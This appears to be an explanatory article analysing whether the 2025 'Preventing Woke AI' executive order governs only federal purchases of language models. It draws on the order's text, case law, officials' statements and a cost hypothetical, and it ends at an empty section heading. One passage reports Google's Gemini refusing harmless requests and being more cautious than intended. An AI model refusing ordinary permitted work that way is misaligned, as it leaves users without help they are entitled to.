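# How Trump White House officials defended the 2025 "Preventing Woke AI" order as a rule for federal purchases only

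## What the order requires, and whom it binds

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. LLMs are AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that are trained on large bodies of text and answer users' prompts in ordinary language. American conservatives use "woke" as a disapproving term for progressive views on race, sex and gender.

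White House officials defended the order by saying that it applied only to federal purchases and left companies free to sell any model to other customers. Critics thought it reached further. The digital rights group EFF described it as an effort to "strong-arm" AI companies into modifying their models, and according to the Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), technology companies would in reality have to conform to the administration's ideology.

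### The government as buyer and as regulator

In procurement, the government acts as a buyer of goods and services, and officials routinely set conditions that they could not impose on the public at large. A company that dislikes the conditions can decline them and lose only the sale. A regulator, by contrast, makes rules for a whole market and punishes firms that break them, even those that never deal with the government.

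The First Amendment restrains the government much more tightly when it makes laws than when it buys products and services. Hughes (2025) writes in *Vast procurement powers of US on display* that the government cannot enact laws that bar certain types of speech, but it may send a message through its spending.

This distinction matters less when the buyer is very large. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* described the government as the technology industry's biggest buyer and noted that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each recently secured a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argued that federal procurement can impose a licensing mandate on AI models even though a later order disclaims one. Order 14319 can therefore be a purchasing rule in law and still put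 strong pressure on companies that want federal money. The discussion below is mainly about the law.

### The purpose section and its three examples

The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), has five short sections. Section 1, on the order's purpose, states that "ideological biases or social agendas" distort the output of AI models, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main source. DEI usually refers to programs that aim to widen the representation and fair treatment of different groups. Under DEI, the order lists the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs, and the use of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias.

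Section 1 also contains the basis for the procurement-only claim. It says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" what privately sold AI models do but is obliged, as a buyer, to turn down models that put an ideological agenda ahead of accuracy. "Hesitant" is a weak word for a legal text because it expresses reluctance without forbidding anything, and the section imposes no duties on anyone.

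The order gives three examples of biased output without naming a company. In one, users asked a major AI model for pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers or Vikings, and got figures of the wrong race or sex. The model was clearly Google's Gemini, whose image generator caused a scandal in February 2024. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) described pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a woman as Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025) also mentions the Vikings. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable".

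The order and Google's own account both trace the false pictures to Google's efforts at diversity, but they differ on whether Google knowingly gave up accuracy to achieve it. According to the order, the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also wrote that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

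The order's next example is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. This probably comes from a test in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, in which Gemini was "hesitant" to celebrate white people's achievements in pictures but did so for Black, Native American and Asian people. However, the order attributes the case to "another AI model", which does not fit Gemini if taken literally. Microsoft's Copilot is a second candidate, because it also failed on that request only for white people in a follow-up test, Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*. ChatGPT returned a picture of planets, books and a DNA helix, with no people in it.

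The last example, in which a model held that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, comes from a question to Google's Gemini about Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reported that Gemini's reply began with "No". Musk called the answer alarming. But Daily Dot (2024) found that Musk's own chatbot Grok, which he had promoted as an anti-woke alternative, had given one user nearly the same answer, while other users got more nuanced ones. Such an absurd reply is therefore poor evidence that a particular developer had an agenda.

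All of these incidents involved chatbots that anyone could use, not systems that an agency had bought. The order uses examples from the public market to justify a rule for federal contracts, so it is easy to see why critics suspected that officials had the public market in mind. The rule also fits the examples poorly. Section 2 defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", but two of the three complaints are about pictures. (Google had built Gemini's image feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2.) The principles cover image generators only if agency heads choose to extend them, and section 4 makes some provision for this.

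### The two principles and the contract terms

The order's central provision, Section 3, requires agency heads, consistent with applicable law, to procure only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two Unbiased AI Principles. "Agency" means the executive and military departments, independent establishments and wholly owned government corporations. The definition does not cover Congress, the courts or the states.

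The truth-seeking principle requires an LLM to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and it must admit uncertainty when the reliable evidence is patchy or conflicting.

Ideological neutrality has two parts. Models must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not tilt their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a partisan argument for a federal speechwriter who asks for one.

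Section 4 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out such orders, 120 days to issue guidance on applying these principles. OMB later issued it in a memorandum. The guidance had to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. It also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Such an exception does not guarantee looser rules. In January 2026, according to Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned the Defense Department from using models with ideological "tuning".

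The order's most important concession to vendors was requiring OMB to let them meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Where practicable, OMB also had to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training and that companies guard closely.

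Nine days after the signing, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that a company which discloses its system prompt counts as ideologically neutral (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*). That is probably too generous. The disclosure clause covers only the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". The separate requirements that LLMs be neutral tools and truth-seeking have no such exception. A system prompt also doesn't reveal a slant that a model picked up in training, which is where the order places the fault in its Gemini example.

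The order is enforced through contracts. As far as the law allows, every federal contract for an LLM signed after the OMB guidance must require the model to comply with the principles. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable, and they had 90 days from the guidance to adopt procedures for checking compliance. A vendor that breaks the terms gets "a reasonable period to cure" the fault. If it doesn't and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the decommissioning costs, presumably the expense of taking the system out of service. The order neither estimates nor caps these costs. They could be large for a model that an agency uses in many of its daily operations, and a vendor would have to account for that risk in its price without knowing how a future official will interpret "neutral".

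Companies have work to do before any dispute begins. Orrick's *How Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Orders Will Impact U.S. Technology* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, warned vendors to review their training data, system prompts and alignment strategies (methods for shaping a model's behavior), and to expect requests for documentation and possibly audits. Others were more relaxed. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute, who had feared an overly prescriptive order, told Oremus that this one would be "straightforward to comply with". Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI found the text "pretty reasonable", provided that officials focus on disclosure and avoid ideological pressure.

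### Does the text regulate anyone outside a contract?

The order's terms on whom it binds support the claim that it covers only procurement. The duties with legal consequences fall on officials. The OMB director must issue guidance, and agency heads must buy, write contracts and adopt procedures accordingly. A company that stays out of federal contracting has no duties under the order. It needs no license, faces no fine, and may keep selling a chatbot that violates both principles. A company that sells to an agency takes on its duties by signing the contract, and the order's penalty for a breach is contractual.

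Two pieces of wording fit less easily with the claim that the order governs only federal purchases. The first, "Developers shall not intentionally encode," reads like a regulation, though in context it describes what agencies may buy, and no developer can legally breach it unless a contract is involved. The second is the standard for how a company "developed" a model, which differs from an ordinary product specification. An agency that orders trucks can check their payload, but here the agency must ask what the company did and intended during development, and much of that development may also serve the company's public products. This leads to the worry about spillover, in which a company changes the models it sells to the public to satisfy a government buyer.

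The company that pays may also not be the one the standard describes. An agency may well get its LLM through a cloud company that did not train it. As the vendor, the cloud company would then bear the decommissioning costs for another firm's choices. It would have strong reason to demand that the developer meet the standard, even if the developer had no federal contract of its own.

Section 4 helps to settle the scope. The mandatory contract terms must require that "the procured LLM comply", which points to the model the agency buys and to no other. Rozenshtein reads the order the same way. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, put to him a company with a "Woke GPT" for the public, a "traditional family values GPT" and a separate model for the federal government. Only the government's model matters, Rozenshtein answered, "at least within this EO"; he would not vouch for how procurement works in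 practice. (Rozenshtein has since joined the staff of Anthropic, which sells LLMs to the government, according to the speaker notes for Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus, in *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*.)

Before the signing, he recalled, some people had feared a much broader rule, under which agencies would judge a company by every model it makes, including those for the public. That "would've been a huge deal", he said. A company could not have complied by preparing a special federal version and would have had to change everything it sold or give up government business. There was some basis for the fear, because the administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, framed its matching recommendation around developers rather than models.

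### The constitutional objection and the reply to it

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, objected as soon as Trump signed the order. Axios reported the group's argument that the Supreme Court does not let the government use its spending authority to control contractors' speech outside the scope of the contract.

The case law behind this is mostly about grants. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from advocating abortion and required clinics to keep those projects separate from their other work. The Court reasoned that a clinic could still advocate abortion through programs independent of the federal project.

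In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a funding condition by six votes to two. Congress had attached two conditions to its funding for the fight against AIDS. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting the legalization or practice of prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Only the policy requirement was before the Court. The Court reasoned that an organization cannot profess a belief when it spends federal money and deny that belief "on its own time and dime", so the requirement also controlled what the organization said outside the program. Chief Justice John Roberts drew from the precedents a distinction between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the program.

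Under that test, the procurement-only claim matters for AI. A rule against buying from any company that offers a "woke" chatbot to the public would look much like the policy requirement, since the company would have to give up speech that the government never paid for. A rule that covers only the purchased model resembles the one in *Rust*. A company can supply a neutral model to an agency and an opinionated one to the public without contradicting itself, which the AIDS groups could not do with their beliefs. Kit Walsh of EFF, an opponent of the policy, accepted the distinction. In a statement included in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Walsh wrote that the government can choose to buy only services that meet its criteria, but cannot stop developers from providing other services to other users.

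Rozenshtein goes further, inferring that because the government may hold viewpoints when it speaks for itself, it may be equally selective about tools for its own use. He suspects that the drafters chose procurement partly because it avoids so many legal problems. In a later article, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), he judged the order "likely constitutional". The inference from grants to purchases is plausible, and if anything an agency that buys a tool for its own staff should have more freedom than one that funds other people's speech. But neither *Rust* nor the AIDS case involved a purchase, let alone one of software that generates text.

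The Court has also admitted that its line "is hardly clear", because the government can always describe a contested condition as part of the program. It warned against that move in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), a case about limits on what federally funded legal-aid lawyers could argue against welfare laws. The word "developed" makes the same move possible here. If the government defines the product as a model whose developer encoded no ideology, the developer's training choices become part of what it is buying, even where those choices also shape the version everyone else uses. Rozenshtein conceded that large spillover onto general users would allow a First Amendment argument based on the order's effects, but he did not expect that to happen.

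CDT's other complaints apply even if the order covers only federal purchases. The group called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, and a vague standard is harmful within federal contracts as well as outside them. Its vice president of policy, Samir Jain, told Oremus that the order is itself partisan because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. Jain suspected that officials would treat any information about transgender care as "woke". If the government may prefer viewpoints in the tools it buys, as Rozenshtein holds, this one-sidedness is constitutional, but it is hard to reconcile with the order's principle of ideological neutrality.

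Rozenshtein doubted that the courts would get to decide, because a company hoping to sell the government an enormous AI system probably would not want to sue it first.

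## What the White House said on the day of signing

The order might never come before a judge, so companies have to work out its reach partly from what officials say about it. On July 23, 2025, the White House briefed reporters, published the AI Action Plan, issued a fact sheet on the order, and held a ceremony at which Trump gave a speech and signed the order.

A senior White House official gave the narrowest description of the order on a call with reporters that morning, presenting it as a rule for the models agencies buy. According to FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan*, the official expected the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, to write contract language for "LLMs procured by the federal government", and said DEI was the administration's main concern. The day's other statements also mentioned federal purchases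 but went beyond them.

### The fact sheet

The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, states the same limit in its first sentence, which concerns AI models "procured by the Federal government". Its summary of the order's terms is accurate and describes no duties for companies without federal contracts.

The White House gave broader reasons for the order. It wrote that Trump "is protecting Americans from biased AI outputs", and that AI "will shape how Americans learn, access information, and navigate their daily lives". Some of this is consistent with a rule about purchases. If an agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits, a biased model could mislead the people who use it, and a purchasing rule would protect them. The fact sheet supports this reading by mentioning the "information and services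 provided to the American people" by the government.

But people who use AI to learn history mostly use commercial products rather than an agency's chatbot, so a rule about federal purchases can protect them only if companies change those products too. The White House came close to promising this when it wrote that "by requiring truth-seeking and ideologically neutral AI models" the government "ensures reliable, objective information for Americans". This statement omits the limit to purchased models that was clear in the first sentence.

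The fact sheet also omits the order's remark that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" private models, an obvious line to quote to anyone worried about the order's reach. The omission may only reflect what the White House wanted to advertise. The fact sheet ends with a list of Trump's other actions against DEI, nearly all of which concern the government's own conduct, such as its contracting, the Foreign Service and the Federal Aviation Administration. The list makes the order look like one more step in removing DEI from the government.

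A narrow rule can have a broad purpose and still be narrow, just as a city that buys electric buses out of concern for the climate has not regulated anyone's car. The fact sheet is therefore weak evidence about what the order covers, but fairly good evidence that officials hoped to affect the AI that ordinary Americans use.

### A test of developers in the AI Action Plan

Three officials signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. One principle they wanted to run through the whole plan was that "our AI systems must be free from ideological bias".

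"Our" could mean the government's systems, but it more likely means the country's. Earlier in the introduction, the same officials wrote of American AI "from our advanced semiconductors to our models to our applications", and the government makes few of those. They also justified the principle by saying that AI shapes how Americans "consume information", which suggests they meant products that the public uses.

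The detailed recommendations come under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", where frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. The section begins with AI's role in work, the media and children's education, and calls for systems "built from the ground up with freedom of speech and expression in mind". Its requirement that AI reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas" is narrower, applying to AI "procured by the Federal government". Only one of the three recommendations that follow is about procurement. It would update federal guidelines so that the government "only contracts with" frontier LLM developers that make sure "their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

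The plan's wording sets a test for developers, whereas the order sets one for the model an agency buys. The company in Frazier's hypothetical sells a "Woke GPT" to the public and a separate, neutral model to the government. It passes the order's test because the model the government buys complies. Under the plan's wording, an official could reject the company because one of "their systems" is not objective, even if no agency had complained about the model it was using. A developer test would also give officials a reason to examine everything a company sells, including products launched after it signs a contract.

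That would make the policy similar to the one the Supreme Court struck down in the AIDS case, where the condition also applied to recipients outside the funded program. Kit Walsh of EFF accepted that the government may choose its own services, but told FedScoop that it may not use that power "to punish a publisher" for offering AI services with ideas the government dislikes.

One sentence in a plan may be weak evidence. "Their systems" could be shorthand for the systems that developers supply to the government. The plan's test is also narrower than the order's in some respects. It covers only frontier developers, while the order covers any LLM, and read literally it would miss a model that an agency buys through a reseller. "Top-down" suggests bias that a company imposes deliberately, rather than bias that a model picks up from its training data, which is similar to the order's ban on "intentionally"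 encoded judgments.

The plan also has little legal force. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a note by lawyers, point out that it is "not a formally binding document". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a research center at Georgetown University, calls the plan's key items "proposals" and treats the order as the step that put the procurement item into effect. Officials chose the narrower test when they wrote the binding order, and agencies must follow the order where it differs from the plan.

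Still, the wider version spread. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reported that the order banned agencies from contracting with companies that operate partisan chatbots, a description that fits the plan better than the order. CSET paraphrased the recommendation as a rule about which LLMs government contractors may use, which would cover an engineering firm that drafts its reports with a chatbot but sells no AI. Given such different accounts from specialists, a company's lawyers might reasonably have prepared for the broadest one.

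The White House's summary of the plan did not help the claim that the order covered only federal purchases. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the plan aimed to "uphold free speech" in frontier models by updating procurement guidelines. On that account, the government would use its purchasing to change frontier models in general.

### The NIST framework

Another of the plan's recommendations on bias is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This recommendation does not concern federal purchases.

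NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, transparency and fairness "with harmful biases managed". NIST intended the framework to be voluntary and to suit organizations of any size or sector. A bank or hospital that has never sold anything to the government can use it to decide what to check before adopting an AI tool.

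This part of the administration's campaign reaches private firms directly, though only as advice. The framework is voluntary, so it never required AI companies to manage the risks connected with the deleted topics, although FedScoop wrote that they "would not be required to manage the risks" after the change. The revision could still affect which problems a firm thinks to look for, especially if it has no AI risk experts of its own.

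The effect may be small. CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so NIST has no such reference to delete. NIST lists the revision among the actions that the plan "tasked" it with, which shows that a nonbinding document can still shape an agency's work. But in August 2026, more than a year later, NIST still described the new version as in progress.

Under the remaining recommendation, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test Chinese frontier models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results as appropriate. The government would again be judging the political content of publicly available models, whether or not an agency wants to buy them. Publishing an evaluation does not ban a model, and neither recommendation contradicts the claim that the *order* covers only purchases. But the two recommendations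 make it hard to claim that the administration's wider policy on AI bias is also limited to purchases.

### Trump's speech

Trump spoke at 5:21 p.m. in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). The Hill & Valley Forum and the *All-In* podcast hosted the event, which featured Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and members of the cabinet.

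In Roll Call's transcript, the passage on woke AI begins about 44 minutes in and lasts less than three minutes. Trump had already described the day's other two orders, on permits for data centers and on AI exports. He introduced the woke AI order by saying that "once and for all we are getting rid of woke", without mentioning purchases.

Trump then turned to the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories. He complained that companies that took the money "have to hire lots of woke people" and called the guidelines "impossible". CSET describes the Biden policy as tying subsidies to a range of commitments, such as providing childcare for workers. The complaint was awkward because Trump was about to sign an order that also attaches conditions about ideology to federal money for technology companies. A defender could reply that the chip conditions governed how a company ran itself, while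 the order only describes a product that the government wants. That reply is fair for a test of purchased models, but it would be much weaker for the test of developers that the White House had recommended earlier the same day.

Trump's description of the order itself was close to its text. He said he would sign an order "banning the federal government from procuring AI technology" infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas, and gave critical race theory as an example. "AI technology" is broader than the LLMs that the order covers, but the ban he described applies to the government and contains no command to companies. He added that the government "will deal only with AI that pursues truth, fairness and strict impartiality". "Deal" is looser than "procure", but it still describes the government's own choices, and the test applies to the AI, not to its maker.

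About twenty seconds later, after remarking that it was now "so uncool to be woke", Trump said, "I encourage all American companies to join us", and asked them to keep "poisonous Marxism" out of technology. This appeal went beyond procurement, since it covered all companies and all technology. The order contains nothing that corresponds to it, and a company that ignored it would break no rule.

Officials could cite Trump's description of the ban to support the claim that the order covers only federal purchases, but he did not say, in this passage or elsewhere in the ceremony, that it leaves private models alone. His closest remarks came a few minutes later and were about regulation in general. He accused the previous administration of restricting AI in order to "centralize it, censor it, control it, weaponize it", called his own approach "the exact opposite", and warned that too much regulation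 would kill the source of American genius. But he also said "you're going to have regulation", only "sensible, smart regulation".

Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, who presented the orders for signature, gave the last description of the day. He said the order would ensure ideological neutrality "when the federal government procures or promotes different AI models". The order has no rule about promotion, so Scharf probably misspoke. He may have carried the word over from the export order, which he had presented less than a minute before as a way to "promote" American models abroad. If he meant it literally, the neutrality test would also apply to models that the government helps companies sell to foreign customers, and the claim that the order covers only purchases would be wrong.

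### Two readings of the exhortation

Trump's appeal to companies can be read as ordinary political speech. Presidents often urge businesses to hire more people, lower prices or build factories at home, and such appeals are not usually considered regulation. Trump used the mild verb "encourage" and attached no reward or penalty to it. He addressed "all American companies", most of which will never sell an LLM, and argued that being woke had gone out of fashion. A president who thinks biased AI is bad for the country would naturally want both private companies and federal agencies to avoid it.

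The appeal can also work as a signal to companies that want federal business. They heard it about half a minute after learning that the government would refuse biased AI, and it came from the president, whose administration would decide what counts as biased. Axios made a similar point about the order as a whole, writing that companies would now have to weigh content decisions against "the whims of the Trump administration". A company unsure how an agency will interpret "neutral" could take the president's stated dislikes as the best available guide, and applying them to every product might be the cheapest way to be safe.

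Trump's next remarks make the second reading more plausible. He called Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, a communist and said that Mamdani would depend on the White House for money, which he would not get "until he shapes up". Trump was talking about a city, not AI companies, but the executives in the audience had just heard him treat federal money as a way to change the behavior of people whose politics he opposes.

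The two readings are compatible, because a contractor can act on a remark that a president meant as rhetoric. The first is right about the law. Whether the second is right depends on what companies did after the speech. The pressure would have varied by company. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics told FedScoop that federal procurement can put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms that rely more on government buyers. The largest developers have other customers, though Ryan Hauser of George Mason University's Mercatus Center expected that they too would have to spend more on auditing their models to meet what he called "an impossible standard".

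Trump told the audience that other countries did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models either, which implies that the policy would help American companies sell abroad. But Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, told FedScoop that if the policy succeeded in shaping American models, the country would lose international customers "who won't want models shaped by a foreign government's whims". That could happen only if the order affected models sold outside federal contracts, since foreign customers have no reason to care about a version sold only to US agencies.

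## David Sacks's defence and the effect on public models

David Sacks, Trump's top adviser on AI, spoke several times between July 23 and August 1, 2025 about what the order meant for AI companies, and his answers were not all consistent. His remarks matter more than most officials' because, according to Axios, he designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI. Sacks is a former PayPal executive and a host of the *All-In* podcast. Fortune (2025) noted that he had criticized "woke AI" for more than a year, since Google released the image generator that drew Black Founding Fathers.

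### From the press call to the July 26 thread

Sacks first defended the order in narrow terms. Axios identified him as the official who told reporters on a call the morning of the signing that GSA would write the contract language, and quoted him as saying "really DEI is the main one". Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025), published some days later, did not name Sacks but said the official on the call gave few details of how the government would screen for DEI.

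Soon afterwards, Sacks also focused on purchases in a post on X, writing that "the federal government will not be buying WokeAI". He wrote that, for a definition of "woke", there was "only one person to call", meaning Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who has fought DEI programs at colleges and workplaces. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report, quotes Rufo's reply that he had also helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems".

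Rufo probably used "operating constitutions" to mean the written principles that AI companies use to train and instruct their models, such as what Anthropic calls the constitution for its Claude models. These documents shape the chatbots that companies sell to everyone, so work on this purchasing rule seems to have included a study of public products. That fits the order's three examples, which all came from public chatbots. Studying public products does not widen the order's terms, since a buyer would naturally examine what is already on sale to find its faults.

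In a thread on July 26, Sacks wrote that the order "discourages tech companies from writing DEI into their models", this time without limiting the point to models the government buys.

### The *All-In* discussion

Sacks gave a fuller defence about a week after the signing, in All-In Podcast's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan*. He began with the reasons for the order, arguing that before Trump's election the country was on track to repeat in AI the censorship he believed social media companies had practised. He thought AI would have been worse, because people usually find out when a platform censors someone, whereas a model could rewrite history without anyone noticing. "It would have been brainwashing our kids," he said. Children rarely use software that federal agencies buy, so this complaint was about public products.

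David Friedberg, a co-host, then said that private companies should keep the right to make whatever AI they want, and that the order meant only that the government would not procure ideologically biased AI. "Yes. Exactly," Sacks answered. He said that the administration had been "very careful about the first amendment issues" and that if "a private company wants to put out a biased AI product", officials would not tell people they couldn't use it. Sacks said officials would only refuse to spend taxpayers' money on models that had given up accuracy for an ideological agenda. About three minutes later, Friedberg asked whether Sacks would write neutrality into law for everyone if he could. Sacks said no, adding that "we understand the difference between public procurement and private speech".

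Sacks was answering leading questions from a friend, so his agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be in a hostile interview. But he brought up the First Amendment himself and gave the same answer when Friedberg pressed him. The exchange is good evidence that the order's designers knew the legal limit and meant to stay within it.

Between those two answers, however, Sacks called the order "a little bit of a shot across the bow" of Silicon Valley companies. He summed up the warning as "you need to play it straight" and "You need to be ideologically unbiased". When another host, Jason Calacanis, added "As the default", Sacks repeated the phrase but then limited it to sales to the government, where he said a company must not put its own values ahead of accuracy. It is hard to tell whether he was warning companies as government contractors or as makers of chatbots in general, and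 he may not have had a firm view.

Sacks also said that woke AI had been a much bigger concern six months earlier, and that since Trump's election it seemed to be "going away on its own". He said the order was there to make sure it "doesn't come back from the dead". He was describing a trend across the industry, and he gave no example of a biased model in use at a federal agency.

Calacanis compared the order to the administration's approach to universities: "You could have a biased university. We're just not gonna fund it." Sacks did not object, though the comparison is awkward for his side because it describes a test of the whole institution. That is closer to the AI Action Plan's test of developers than to the order's test of the model an agency buys.

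### What "discourages" implies

As a statement about law, "discourages" is consistent with what Sacks told Friedberg, since any large buyer discourages sellers from making what it refuses to buy. Sacks hoped the order would have this effect.

Sacks's remark about a shot across the bow contradicts a broader version of the procurement-only claim, in which the order leaves public models as they are. Sacks never quite promised that. He came closest about a minute before the remark, when he agreed with Friedberg that the government was "not trying to instruct private companies how to operate".

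"Discourages" is also hard to reconcile with the standard that Sacks applied to President Biden. On the podcast, he said that Biden's executive order on AI had about 20 pages "encouraging DEI values to be infused into AI models". Two minutes later he said that the Biden administration had "required" this, which is a stronger claim, and that it had failed to distinguish government procurement from private models. If encouragement from the White House counts as interference with private models, so does an order that discourages the same values. Sacks could answer that he wants only neutrality, whereas Biden wanted an ideology, but he would then be giving a reason to prefer his kind of pressure and conceding that the order puts pressure on private models.

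If anyone brings the First Amendment challenge based on spillover that Rozenshtein thought possible, they could also cite the July 26 thread to argue that one of the order's designers wanted the spillover, though judges would probably give more weight to the order's text. Without waiting for evidence of spillover, the office of Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent letters to AI companies that objected to the use of procurement power to press political viewpoints on them and urged each to fight "this unconstitutional executive order".

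### How a purchasing rule could change public models

The objection that the order would also affect public models starts with its vague standard. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a technology research center at Brown University and served in OSTP under Biden, told Route Fifty that the ambiguity lets the administration decide what is acceptable, giving it "power and control over the outputs of the LLMs that companies are producing". Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, compared the order with China's approach, in which a regulator audits and approves AI models before release. He told the AP that the Trump administration had chosen a "softer but still coercive route" that puts companies under strong pressure to censor themselves and "keep the money flowing".

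Trump had used federal spending in a similar way before. Axios recalled that in his first term he ordered agencies to review whether their advertising money went to platforms accused of censorship. That order targeted how platforms treated their users in general, which had little to do with the quality of the advertising space.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute rejected the comparison with China. The order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", he told the AP, and only requires companies to disclose any intentional methods they use to guide a model. He overstates what disclosure can do under the order, but he is right that it contains no list of banned answers like the one Chinese companies must build into their filters.

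Others said companies might make separate versions for the government. A former senior AI official at a federal agency told Route Fifty that the order could produce "different classes of models", with one for agencies and another for the public. Neil Sahota, an inventor at IBM, suggested to Michigan Public (2025) that companies might release "anti-woke" chatbots with fewer safeguards to win federal business. The public could then keep using the same models. Whether a company would choose this depends on what it would have to change in the model and how much that would cost.

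Suppose a hypothetical company trains one base model, sells it to the public as a chatbot and also supplies it to a federal agency. When agency staff use the model to draft job advertisements, it keeps adding a sentence encouraging people from underrepresented groups to apply. An official objects that nobody asked for the addition.

If the habit comes from the company's system prompt, the company can disclose the prompt to the agency and argue that it has been open about its judgments. If the official still objects, the company can write a separate system prompt for the government without the line about inclusive wording. This takes little work, and the public chatbot stays the same.

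But the habit may instead come from training, because the people who rated the model's practice answers preferred the inclusive ones. In that case, the system prompt would show no sign of it. The company could use a government prompt to instruct the model to leave diversity out unless the user asks, which would probably work most of the time. For a more reliable result, it has to retrain the model. It can retrain a separate copy for the government, which it must then test and update alongside the public version. If it retrains the shared model instead, the change spills over to the public, and a bakery owner in Ohio who wants help with a job advertisement will also get a draft without the diversity sentence.

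Suppose the federal contract is worth $20 million a year in profit. A separate government model would cost $5 million a year, while retraining the shared model would cost $1 million and drive away public customers worth another $2 million. The company will retrain the shared model, since $3 million is less than $5 million. If retraining would instead drive away customers worth $10 million, the company will pay for two models. The contract is large enough to make compliance worthwhile in both cases, but whether the public's model changes depends on which way of complying is cheaper. A company might therefore alter its public product for a customer that accounts for a small part of its sales.

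Companies may also have political reasons to retrain the model they offer to everyone instead of building a separate one for the government. Doing so would please a president who has urged all American companies to reject "Marxism" in technology, and it would be safer if officials later judge developers as a whole. Brookings, which called the policy "coerced ideological compliance", argued that the burden would fall hardest on smaller developers, while companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet could absorb the cost. A small developer that cannot afford a second model has to change the one all its customers use or give up the federal contract.

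Sacks would presumably welcome the removal of the extra sentence from the bakery owner's draft, and some users would agree with him, since they never asked for it. But Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center complained in The American Bazaar (2025) of "frontier labs just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". The next administration could use the same contracts to ask companies to restore the sentence.

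### What companies said and did

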